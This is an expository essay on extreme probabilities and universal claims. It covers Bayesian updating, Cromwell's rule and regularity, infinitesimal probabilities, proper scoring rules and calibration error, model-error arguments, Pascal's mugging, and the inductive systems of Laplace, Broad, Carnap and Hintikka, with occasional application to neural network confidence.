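# Extreme probabilities in AI beliefs: priors, universal claims and calibration

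## Belief as probability, and the cost of being certain

An extreme probability is exactly 0 or 1, or very close to either. A reasoner that gives a claim probability 0 can never come to accept it, whatever the evidence, and one that gives it one chance in a trillion needs a great deal of evidence before the claim is worth considering. Philosophers and statisticians have long argued about this problem, and it now matters in artificial intelligence too, because neural networks produce probabilities for words, diagnoses and future events, many of them very close to 0 or 1. The hardest cases are universal claims, such as "all ravens are black", which cover every member of a class, including those nobody has observed.

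Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy, treats belief as a matter of degree. A traveller who is 80% confident that a train will arrive on time has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians hold that credences should obey the probability calculus (none is negative, and credences in rival possibilities that cover every case add up to 1) and should change in a fixed way when evidence arrives. The mathematics does not depend on whether machines have beliefs, which is disputed. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice of which facts about a situation to use and a function that turns those facts into a number. A rain forecast, a casino's odds and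 a neural network's output all fit that description. An AI system's "belief" can mean a number produced in this way.

### Learning from evidence

The prior is the probability a reasoner holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The standard way from one to the other is conditionalization: drop every possibility that the evidence rules out to probability 0, then multiply all the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Bayes' rule gives the result, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Then

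posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A claim with a prior of one in a million starts at odds of 1 to 999,999. If each observation is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to about 1 to 100,000 after one observation, about 1 to 1,000 after three, and about even after six. Three more bring the probability to 99.9%. This calculation assumes that the observations are independent given whether the claim is true or false, so six copies of the same news story count as one observation.

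On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. The log-odds, or logit, of a claim is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a neural network's raw output, before it becomes a probability, is on this scale. In base 10, the claim above starts near −6 and each observation adds 1. A prior of one in a trillion starts near −12 and needs twelve such observations to reach even odds. So a finite amount of evidence can correct a mistaken near-certainty. The mistake does fairly little harm when evidence is plentiful, but it may be disastrous when evidence comes only once or too late to act on.

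A prior of exactly 0 gives odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio. In log-odds, the prior is minus infinity, and no number of observations can raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surprising evidence for a hypothesis raises its credence a great deal "unless it is zero to begin with". Evidence can't lower a prior of 1 either. Someone who gives probability 1 to "all ravens are black" and then sees a white one has observed an event of probability 0, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Cromwell's rule is the advice to keep 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, though Bayesians disagree about whether rationality requires it.

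Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians think that evidence and general principles determine it, or nearly do, and many of them think a reasoner without relevant information should spread credence evenly over the possibilities. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign changed: H = −Σ p log p. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, and a coin certain to land heads has 0 bits.

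### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition of a proper rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The two strictly proper rules that dominate practice are the Brier score and the log score. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is (p − y)². The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores in this form. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier,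 who wanted a rule that dishonest forecasters could not game, and the log score to Good in 1952.

Under the Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a loss of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. A badly chosen rule can lead people with moderate beliefs to give extreme reports. For example, the absolute loss is the distance between p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, someone who is 60% confident expects a loss of 0.48 from saying 0.6 but only 0.40 from saying 1. Paying experts in proportion to the probability they gave the actual outcome creates the same incentive, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) classes that payment as improper.

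The log and Brier scores part ways when a confident forecast fails.

| Forecast for a claim that turns out false | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.999998 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

Raising a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999999 reduces log loss by about 0.01 when the claim is true and increases it by 9.2 when the claim is false, so it improves the expected score only if such claims fail less than about once in 900 cases. Under the Brier score, the threshold is once in 200. Raising the forecast from 0.999999 to 1 improves the expected log score only if failure is impossible, but it improves the expected Brier score if such claims fail less than once in two million cases.

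Some forecasters regard this leniency as a defect. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 beats any forecast above twice the true probability. If the chance of an earthquake is one in 1,000, a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of three in 1,000. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that nobody should use the score to evaluate forecasting systems, because it encourages too many forecasts of zero. That conclusion is too strong, since a forecaster who knows the true probability still does best by stating it. But real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of rule therefore depends on how much harm a false certainty would do.

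Under the log score, a single false forecast of 1 makes the average loss infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Researchers therefore limit how close a forecast can get to 0 or 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) restricts forecasts to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which uses scoring rules as training rewards for a language model, restricts them to between 0.001 and 0.999. This caps the log loss at about 6.9, but it also means that any forecast above 0.999 is scored as 0.999.

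A one-sided floor is worse. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the log score stops being proper if any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome is scored as 0.001. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.9999 chance of happening then gets the best expected score by reporting 1. If the event doesn't happen, the floor makes the loss the same for both forecasts, and if it does, 1 scores slightly better than 0.9999.

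### Calibration and what it misses

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 60%, about 60 happen. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Forecasts are grouped into bins of similar probability, often ten of equal width. The ECE is the average absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. If 100 forecasts of 0.9 come true 80 times and 100 forecasts of 0.6 come true 60 times, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applies the measure to neural networks by comparing a network's confidence in its chosen answers with the share that are correct. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the name "estimated calibration error" instead, because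 the number always comes from a finite sample.

A forecaster can be calibrated but useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves this in general: a predictor that always outputs the base rate (the overall frequency of the event), whatever it observes, satisfies the definition of calibration just as well as the true posterior does. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that two calibrated forecasters can even give different probabilities for the same day, such as 60% and 30%.

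The base-rate forecaster's predictions lack sharpness, or refinement, because they don't separate wet days from dry ones. Proper scores reward sharpness. Suppose a second forecaster in the same town says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and both forecasts match how often it rains. Both forecasters have an ECE of 0 over many days, but the average Brier loss is 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the general formula: expected loss equals the difficulty of the problem, plus miscalibration, minus the ability to discriminate between cases. For the second forecaster, this is 0.21 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.17.

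In finite samples, ECE can even rank an uninformative forecaster above an honest one. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) imagine events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows. One who reports each event's true probability gets an ECE of at least one third if each distinct forecast has its own bin, because every forecast is then compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce the problem, but Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that, on all the standard calibration measures they consider, forecasters never score worse by always giving the average of their own probabilities than by reporting those probabilities honestly.

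ECE is also a weak test of probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If a system assigns 0.999999 to each of 1,000 claims and one is false, its ECE is about 0.001, which would pass for excellent even though the claims failed a thousand times as often as forecast. A record with no failures would prove little either, because with a real failure rate of one in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 claims will all be true. Höltgen cites a 1963 paper by Sanders for the claim that even inexperienced weather forecasters can achieve calibration, except for extreme predictions.

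### Questions to keep apart

Exact certainty and near-certainty look the same in a table that rounds both to 100%, but the arguments against them differ. No evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1, whereas six contrary observations, each favoring the alternative by ten to one, bring 0.999999 back to about even odds. Anyone who objects to 0.999999 therefore has to show that the evidence does not support it. Computers can turn near-certainty into exact certainty, because 32-bit arithmetic, common in neural networks, rounds 0.999999999 to exactly 1.

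One can also be highly confident that the next raven will be black and have very low confidence that all ravens are. Suppose each of 10,000 ravens has, independently, a 99.9% chance of being black. The chance that all 10,000 are black is about one in 22,000. A single white raven would refute the universal claim, while seeing black ones cannot prove it as long as any raven remains unseen. Even for the next raven, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Bayes' rule alone does not settle whether seeing a hundred black ravens should raise or lower one's confidence that it will be black, which depends on the prior.

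A system may also report a probability other than the one it should believe. Hartline and colleagues describe a doctor who is judged by the wrong calibration measure and so has reason to state a tumour risk other than the one he or she believes. A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, computes a probability for each possible answer. It can also produce a stated confidence, the probability it gives in words or digits when a user asks how sure it is. A developer could cap every stated confidence at 99% without changing the computed probabilities.

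Several kinds of evidence bear on when a learned system should hold extreme probabilities. Philosophical arguments concern what a reasoner ought to do, though they often assume unlimited time and computing power. Theorems about priors establish which priors ever allow belief in a universal claim to grow, but not whether any trained network resembles one of them. Training experiments can isolate causes by changing one ingredient and holding the others fixed, though it takes separate evidence to show that a result carries over to other models and tasks. On some artificial problems, researchers can compute the exact posterior and compare it with a system's probability case by case. Researchers can test released language models on questions that people actually ask, but they usually measure a frequency over many answers, which is a poor test of any single forecast of 0.999999.

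## Philosophical arguments about probabilities of 0 and 1

### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley wanted the same humility from anyone who assigns probabilities. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes his example, the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Lindley would give this claim a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because someone who gave it zero could not change their mind even if astronauts brought back green cheese. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* notes an exception for claims that logic can prove or refute.

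Philosophers usually discuss a closely related rule called regularity, which says that if a claim is possible, a rational person gives it a probability above 0. In the lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, Hájek considers several meanings of "possible". Logical possibility is too broad, because "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic and a rational person can still rule it out. Metaphysical possibility, which covers every way the world could have been, is also too broad. There could have been no thinking beings, but nobody who wonders about this needs to take it seriously. The most plausible version of regularity covers only "live" possibilities, the ones the person has not ruled out, but Hájek thinks that even this version fails.

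One argument for regularity is Lindley's worry about stubbornness. Another, about betting, goes back to papers that Abner Shimony and John Kemeny published in 1955. Suppose Anna gives a claim probability 0 without having ruled it out. On the usual account, someone with credence p regards p dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Anna's fair price is $0, so she should be content to give such tickets away. But she then loses a dollar if the claim is true and gains nothing if it is false, which no sensible person would call fair. Philosophers now call the requirement that excludes such bets strict coherence, and Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, prove that it is equivalent to regularity even in logics with more than two truth values.

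Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects the betting argument for regularity. He accepts that a credence settles which bets are good at prices above or below the fair one, but denies that it settles what to do at exactly the fair price. At that price, the expected gain is zero whether or not one bets, so a bettor who might lose and cannot win can decline for that reason. The standard betting argument for the laws of probability survives this change. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Each price can be shifted slightly in the bettor's favor, making every bet better than fair, and the loss is still guaranteed if the shifts are small enough. One can therefore drop regularity and keep the other laws.

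If a possible event can have probability 0, expected value no longer decides every choice, a drawback Hájek accepts. He compares a free ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart lands on one exact point with a free ticket that pays nothing. If the point has probability 0, both tickets have an expected value of 0, but the first is clearly better.

Easwaran also answers the stubbornness argument. The textbook definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the evidence, so it is undefined when that probability is 0. Karl Popper and others instead took conditional probability as basic. On their approach, evidence that had probability 0 can raise a claim's probability from 0 to any value. Someone who gave probability 0 to the dart hitting an exact point can therefore accept that it did after learning where it landed. Easwaran adds that if humans can never learn anything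 so exact, it isn't stubborn to keep doubting that the dart hit that point.

This works for the dart example but not for the moon example. Astronauts might return with cheese as a hoax, which means that evidence has a positive probability, and no evidence with a positive probability can raise a claim's probability from 0. Lindley's warning therefore still applies to ordinary claims and evidence.

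### Certainty about logic

*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, a 2008 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, goes further than Lindley and makes no exception for logic. Yudkowsky starts from the log-odds scale, on which the distance between two probabilities is the evidence needed to get from one to the other. The small step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes evidence that favors the claim by ten to one, while the step from 0.502 to 0.503 takes almost none. On this scale, 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every probability between them, so Yudkowsky proposes not to count them as probabilities, much as mathematicians do not count infinity as an integer. He concedes that probability theorists would then have to rederive every theorem that relies on the probabilities of a set of possibilities adding up to 1.

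The log-odds argument shows that no finite amount of evidence can take a reasoner from doubt to certainty. It doesn't rule out being certain from the start, and "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't" needs no evidence. Joyce (2009) states the usual laws of probability in a form that puts logical truths at the top of the scale, which is ordinarily 1, contradictions at the bottom, and everything else in between. Someone who gives the rain sentence a probability of 0.99 would be willing to sell, for $0.995, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains or doesn't rain, and would lose half a cent whether or not it rained. This is a standard Dutch book, so Easwaran's point about ties does not help.

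Yudkowsky replies that a die isn't certain to show a number from one to six, because it could land on its edge or a meteor could hit it. But this only means that the list of six faces is incomplete. With "anything else" added, the list covers every case and the probabilities sum to 1 again. Yudkowsky considers such a catch-all and finds it inelegant.

His position is stronger when the logic is hard. The usual laws of probability require certainty that a theorem follows from its axioms, even if nobody has found the proof. No human can meet that standard, and a mathematician who has checked a 200-page proof once would be foolish to bet her house on it at any odds. The laws describe a reasoner who has unlimited time and makes no mistakes. Anyone who wants rules for a limited reasoner has to weaken them, and the same choice arises for an AI predictor that must assign probabilities to proven statements.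 Lowering every logical truth to 0.999 would not solve the problem, because it would give the rain sentence and the result of the 200-page proof the same probability.

Yudkowsky (2016) also defends a more modest version of the rule, limited to claims about the world, in *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*. He notes that sensible general-purpose priors never give a future observation a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because they always include some hypothesis on which the future differs from the past. This version is compatible with the usual laws of probability and keeps most of what is useful in the 2008 essay.

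### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

However, even some claims about the world that could be true seem to require probability 0. Easwaran imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. A central vertical strip one hundredth as wide as the board has probability 1/100, and one a millionth as wide has probability one in a million. The dart's center could land exactly on the board's vertical center line. That line lies inside every such strip, however narrow, so its probability is smaller than every positive real number.

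Nearly all the points must have probability 0 even if the dart is more likely to land in some places than others. Fewer than 100 mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability above 1/100, and fewer than a million can each have one above one in a million. So one could list all the outcomes with positive probability, starting with the most probable. But a line contains uncountably many points, so even an infinite list leaves out nearly all of them.

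A fair coin raises the same difficulty. If someone tosses it once a second forever, the chance that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. On the ordinary scale it must be 0. But the same is true of every infinite sequence of heads and tails, and one of them will happen.

In 1980 the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed to preserve regularity by using infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to construct a number system, the hyperreals, that contains them and obeys the usual rules of algebra. The dart's exact landing point would then have an infinitesimal probability instead of 0.

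In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that this can't work for the coin. In Easwaran's telling, there are two fair coins. Someone tosses the first once a second from second 1, and the second once a second from second 2. Williamson compares three events:

- The first coin lands heads every time. Call the probability p.
- The first coin lands heads every time from second 2 onwards, whatever happened at second 1. This has probability 2p, because the first event also requires one more head, which has probability 1/2.
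- The second coin lands heads every time. This should have probability 2p, because these tosses match the first coin's tosses from second 2 onwards, one for one. But it should also have probability p, because it is a full infinite run of heads with a fair coin, and the starting time shouldn't matter.

So p = 2p, and p is 0. Hyperreals obey the same algebra, so an infinitesimal value for p leads to the same contradiction.

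A defender of infinitesimals can say that the starting time matters, as Easwaran notes Ruth Weintraub did in 2008. This is a serious drawback, because the probability of the same physical process would then depend on when it began. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* generalizes the objection by showing that, under regularity, shifting or rotating a set of outcomes can change its probability, even for some simple and countable sets. Infinitesimals do not prevent this. Other philosophers think regularity is worth these drawbacks. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, develop a theory that uses infinitesimals to keep regularity and also gives every set of outcomes a probability.

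Hájek describes the dispute as an arms race. Defenders of regularity add more numbers, and their opponents respond with more possibilities, for example by throwing the dart at a line of hyperreals. He cites a proof by Alexander Pruss that regularity always fails when there are more possibilities than probability values. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, answers that nobody has to fix the numbers in advance. For any set of possibilities, however large, one can choose a hyperreal system big enough to give each a positive value. Hájek objects that this abandons the standard theory, which fixes the range of values first, and he wonders what the rule for adding probabilities would look like without it.

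Easwaran's own objection is that infinitesimals contain too much detail. The chance of endless heads can't be 1/2^N, where N is one of the infinitely large numbers in the hyperreal system, because a run of N heads goes on past every ordinary toss and is therefore less probable than endless heads. The chance must exceed 1/2^N for every infinite N, which would make it larger than every infinitesimal. It must also be smaller than every positive real number, and no hyperreal number meets both conditions. Easwaran also argues that no physical agent could have a hyperreal credence in an ordinary claim. If real numbers describe the physical world completely, and the physical facts fix what people believe, some function must turn real numbers into hyperreal credences. Standard set theory can't prove that such a function exists without the axiom of choice, an assumption that certain sets exist, with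 no method for constructing them. This argument is less secure because it relies on contested assumptions about physics and the mind. Easwaran would give the exact line probability 0 and keep a separate record of which possibilities remain open.

I find the case against regularity convincing if "every possibility" includes the exact points on a line. It matters less for claims that people or machines can write down. There are only countably many finite sentences, so one can list them and reserve probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for theories on which they are true, leaving no consistent sentence at 0. The resulting prior no longer treats all landing points equally. Even a small reserved probability can keep a universal claim above 0. Someone who allows a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has heads on both sides must give at least that probability to an endless run of heads. Whether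 "all ravens are black" starts at 0 likewise depends on the prior.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A reasoner who avoids exact 0 and 1 can still be much too confident. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

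P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

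The chance that the report is seriously flawed may even be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all applied the scrutiny of top-tier journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and a flaw that would justify retracting a paper doesn't always affect the figure that matters.

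Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists studied whether it could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but anyone who asks the question must live on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider opened. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the case is good evidence that experts miss flaws but not that they underestimated the danger.

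According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Someone could hold that as an overall credence only if the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, were also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and human reasoning has no track record of being that reliable.

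The most important quantity is the last one, the probability of X if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows this probability for the Large Hadron Collider. In other cases it is easy to estimate. Suppose I calculate that a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, and there is a one in a thousand chance that I have made a mistake. Even if I have, my ticket is still one of millions, so the overall chance hardly changes. The model-error argument therefore rules out tiny probabilities only when they depend on a single argument and one would have little idea what to expect without it. The same applies to probabilities near 1, where an argument for 99.9999999% with the same error rates leaves a probability of about 99.9999%.

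More evidence can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments support the one-in-a-billion figure, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total falls to about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider uses roughly this approach. It argues that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if black holes could persist and lose their charge, those produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed old stars. But a second argument adds much less if it relies on the same theory as the first, because both can fail together.

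Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the average probability to about one in ten million.

### Why a fixed floor fails

A fixed minimum probability, such as 1% for every hypothesis, can't work as a general policy for dealing with the possibility that any argument might be wrong. Take 1,000 hypotheses of which at most one can be true, such as each ticket winning a 1,000-ticket lottery with a single winner. If each gets at least 1%, their probabilities add up to at least 10, but they can't add up to more than 1. Someone who believed these probabilities would pay one cent for each of 1,000 tickets that pay $1 if they win, spending $10 to get back $1.

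The floor also makes probabilities depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. "The moon is cheese" would get at least 1%. But if one lists 100 kinds of cheese and gives each 1%, the total probability that the moon is cheese is 100%.

Lowering the floor only increases the number of mutually exclusive hypotheses it can handle before it becomes contradictory. A floor of one in a million is coherent for up to a million such hypotheses, and a national lottery can have more tickets than that. The limits of 0.001 and 0.999 that some researchers use when they score forecasts are harmless for separate yes-or-no questions but contradictory for more than 1,000 mutually exclusive outcomes. A ceiling has a similar problem with conjunctions. If 1,000 independent claims each have a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%, well below a floor of 0.001 (0.1%).

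One can instead fix a total amount of doubt and divide it. A forecaster might set aside 1% and spread it evenly over the 1,000 tickets, which gives each ticket a probability of at least one in 100,000. Or the forecaster might reserve 1% for "something I haven't thought of". Both approaches are coherent, but the second is harder to use in practice, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something I haven't thought of" is too vague to specify one. Neither approach sets a single minimum probability for all claims. The right amount of doubt about a claim depends on its rivals and on how one came to believe it.

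### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Floors also cause a problem when people use probabilities to make decisions. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic powers to save a billion lives in return. He is almost certainly lying. But someone who never assigns a probability below one in a million, and who weighs outcomes by their probability, would expect the $10 to save 1,000 lives and think it worth paying. If she hesitates, the stranger can promise a trillion lives, which raises the expected number to a million. The floor keeps her from becoming more skeptical as the promise grows, so anyone can take her money by promising to save enough lives. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager about the existence of God.

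The most natural reply is to let the probability fall as the promise grows. Saying "a trillion" is no harder than saying "a billion", but saving a trillion lives would take far greater powers. If the probability falls in proportion to the promise, the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This rules out a floor on probabilities, but removing the floor isn't enough, because Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the probability falls fast enough. And if the stranger is honest, a claim that starts at one in a trillion trillion needs 24 independent pieces of ten-to-one evidence to reach even odds. Protection against muggers therefore brings back some of the stubbornness that Cromwell's rule was supposed to prevent.

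Other replies keep the probability and change the decision rule. One could ignore all chances below some threshold, but a person who ignores 1,000 independent risks of one in two million each has ignored a total risk of about one in 2,000. Another option is to limit how much any outcome can matter. This blocks the mugger's argument but implies that beyond some point, saving more lives adds almost no value. Williamson gives the example of someone so sure of a claim that, for a penny, she should agree to be tortured if it turns out false. Discussing this example in a footnote, Easwaran suggests that people evaluate extremely large payoffs partly by something other than expected utility. He notes that the example would count against probabilities slightly below 1 as much as against 1 itself, and concludes that philosophers should test their intuitions on bets with small payoffs.

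Ord and colleagues consider a related worry: if no risk is ever zero, their argument might prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that the world seems just as likely to end because someone did *not* drop the pencil, so the two risks cancel. This answer is persuasive for the pencil but weaker against the mugger, whose promise gives at least a slight reason to think that paying would save more lives than refusing. When the stakes are large, that slight difference is enough to favor paying.

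*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that taking AI catastrophe seriously is a case of Pascal's mugging. It answers that the objection doesn't apply because the probabilities people claim for such a disaster are far from tiny. If those estimates are sound, this is a good answer and needs no special theory of tiny probabilities. But the estimates have to come from evidence about AI. If someone reached 1% only by refusing to go any lower, the mugging objection would still apply.

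## Mathematical results: when a universal claim can be learned

### Laplace's rule

A reasoner can give a universal claim probability 0 without meaning to. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace treated each observation as a draw with an unknown chance θ of success, and spread their prior evenly over all values of θ between 0 and 1. For ravens, θ is the proportion that are black. This uniform prior favors no value of θ and gives sensible predictions about the next raven, but it gives "all ravens are black" probability 0, and no number of black ravens can raise that.

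If someone knew θ, the chance that n ravens are all black would be θⁿ. Averaging θⁿ over the uniform prior gives 1/(n + 1). By the same calculation, the chance that n + 1 ravens are all black is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next raven is black after n black ones:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. After 10 black ravens it gives 11/12, and after 98 it gives 99%. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) recounts how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance that it would not rise the next day at one in 1,826,215. Laplace added that anyone who understands what causes the days and seasons should be far more confident that it will rise.

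The trouble starts with longer predictions. The chance that the next m ravens are all black is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 99.9%, but the probability that the next 1,000 are all black is only about 50%, and for the next million it is 0.1%. The probability falls to 0 as the number of future ravens grows. If the supply of ravens is endless, "all ravens are black" therefore has probability 0 after any number of black ravens.

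This happens because a prior spread smoothly over an interval gives every single point, including θ = 1, probability 0, as with the dart that lands on an exact line. Popper's approach to conditional probability doesn't help here, because a run of n black ravens has a positive probability under this prior.

A slightly weaker claim doesn't have this problem. The probability that at least 99% of ravens are black starts at 1% and rises to 99.996% after 1,000 ravens have been observed, all of them black. Hutter considers settling for such claims instead of strict universal ones, which he finds reasonable but unattractive. The weaker claim allows 10,000 white ravens in a million, so the two claims differ greatly in practice.

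### A finite number of ravens

The world contains only finitely many ravens, so one might blame the infinite population. The philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that the problem remains without it. Suppose there are N ravens, and each possible number of black ones, from 0 to N, has the same prior probability of 1/(N + 1). A random sample of n ravens turns out to be all black. If all N are black, this result was certain, and its overall probability is 1/(n + 1), as before. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that all N ravens are black:

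(n + 1)/(N + 1)

This is roughly the share of the population already checked. With a million ravens, observing 1,000 black ones gives the law a probability of 0.1%, and reaching 90% requires observing about 900,000. The probability that the next raven is black is still (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the population size. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Broad's result contradicted the common view among scientists at the time that a simple law could become very probable long before anyone had examined nearly every case.

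### Carnap and Hintikka

Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of the 1940s and 1950s trying to build a logic of induction, ran into the same problem. His 1952 book *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* describes a family of prediction rules. If there are k kinds of things, and n observations include n₁ of the first kind, the probability that the next one is of the first kind is

(n₁ + λ/k)/(n + λ)

The number λ works like a number of imaginary observations, divided evenly among the kinds. With two colors and λ = 2, the predictions follow Laplace's rule. A larger λ makes the predictions respond more slowly to evidence.

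For any positive λ, the chance that the next raven is an exception after n black ones shrinks only about as fast as 1/n. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, these chances add up to infinity, which makes the probability of never meeting an exception 0. If λ is 0, the prediction equals the observed frequency, so a single black raven makes it certain that all the others will be black. Hutter calls such predictions unacceptably overconfident. So no value of λ in Carnap's continuum lets confidence in the law grow gradually.

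Carnap accepted this consequence. He argued that people who use a law need confidence in its next instance or next few instances, not in the whole law. That is a fair answer for someone about to look at one raven, but it is less convincing for anyone who needs a law to hold many times without exception. The rule that gives a 99.9% probability that the next raven is black gives a 0.1% probability that the next million all are.

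Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician, found a way around the problem in the 1960s. He first asked which kinds of things exist, and then in what proportions. In a language whose only predicates are "raven" and "black", there are four kinds of things: black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens, and things that are neither. A constituent, in Hintikka's terms, is a complete list of the kinds that exist. Four kinds allow 15 constituents, excluding the empty world, and "all ravens are black" is true in the seven that contain no non-black ravens. If all 15 have equal prior probabilities, the law has a prior probability of 7/15.

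Evidence then favors the constituent that contains only the kinds people have seen. A constituent with additional kinds gives some probability to observing them, so it becomes less probable relative to the smaller one each time they don't appear. As the number of observations grows without limit, the probability of the smallest constituent that fits them approaches 1. Hintikka's systems also have a parameter that sets how strongly the prior favors worlds with many kinds of things. When it is infinite, the system becomes one of Carnap's, and universal claims again have probability 0. These systems cover only simple languages, without relations such as "is a parent of", and richer languages need a different construction.

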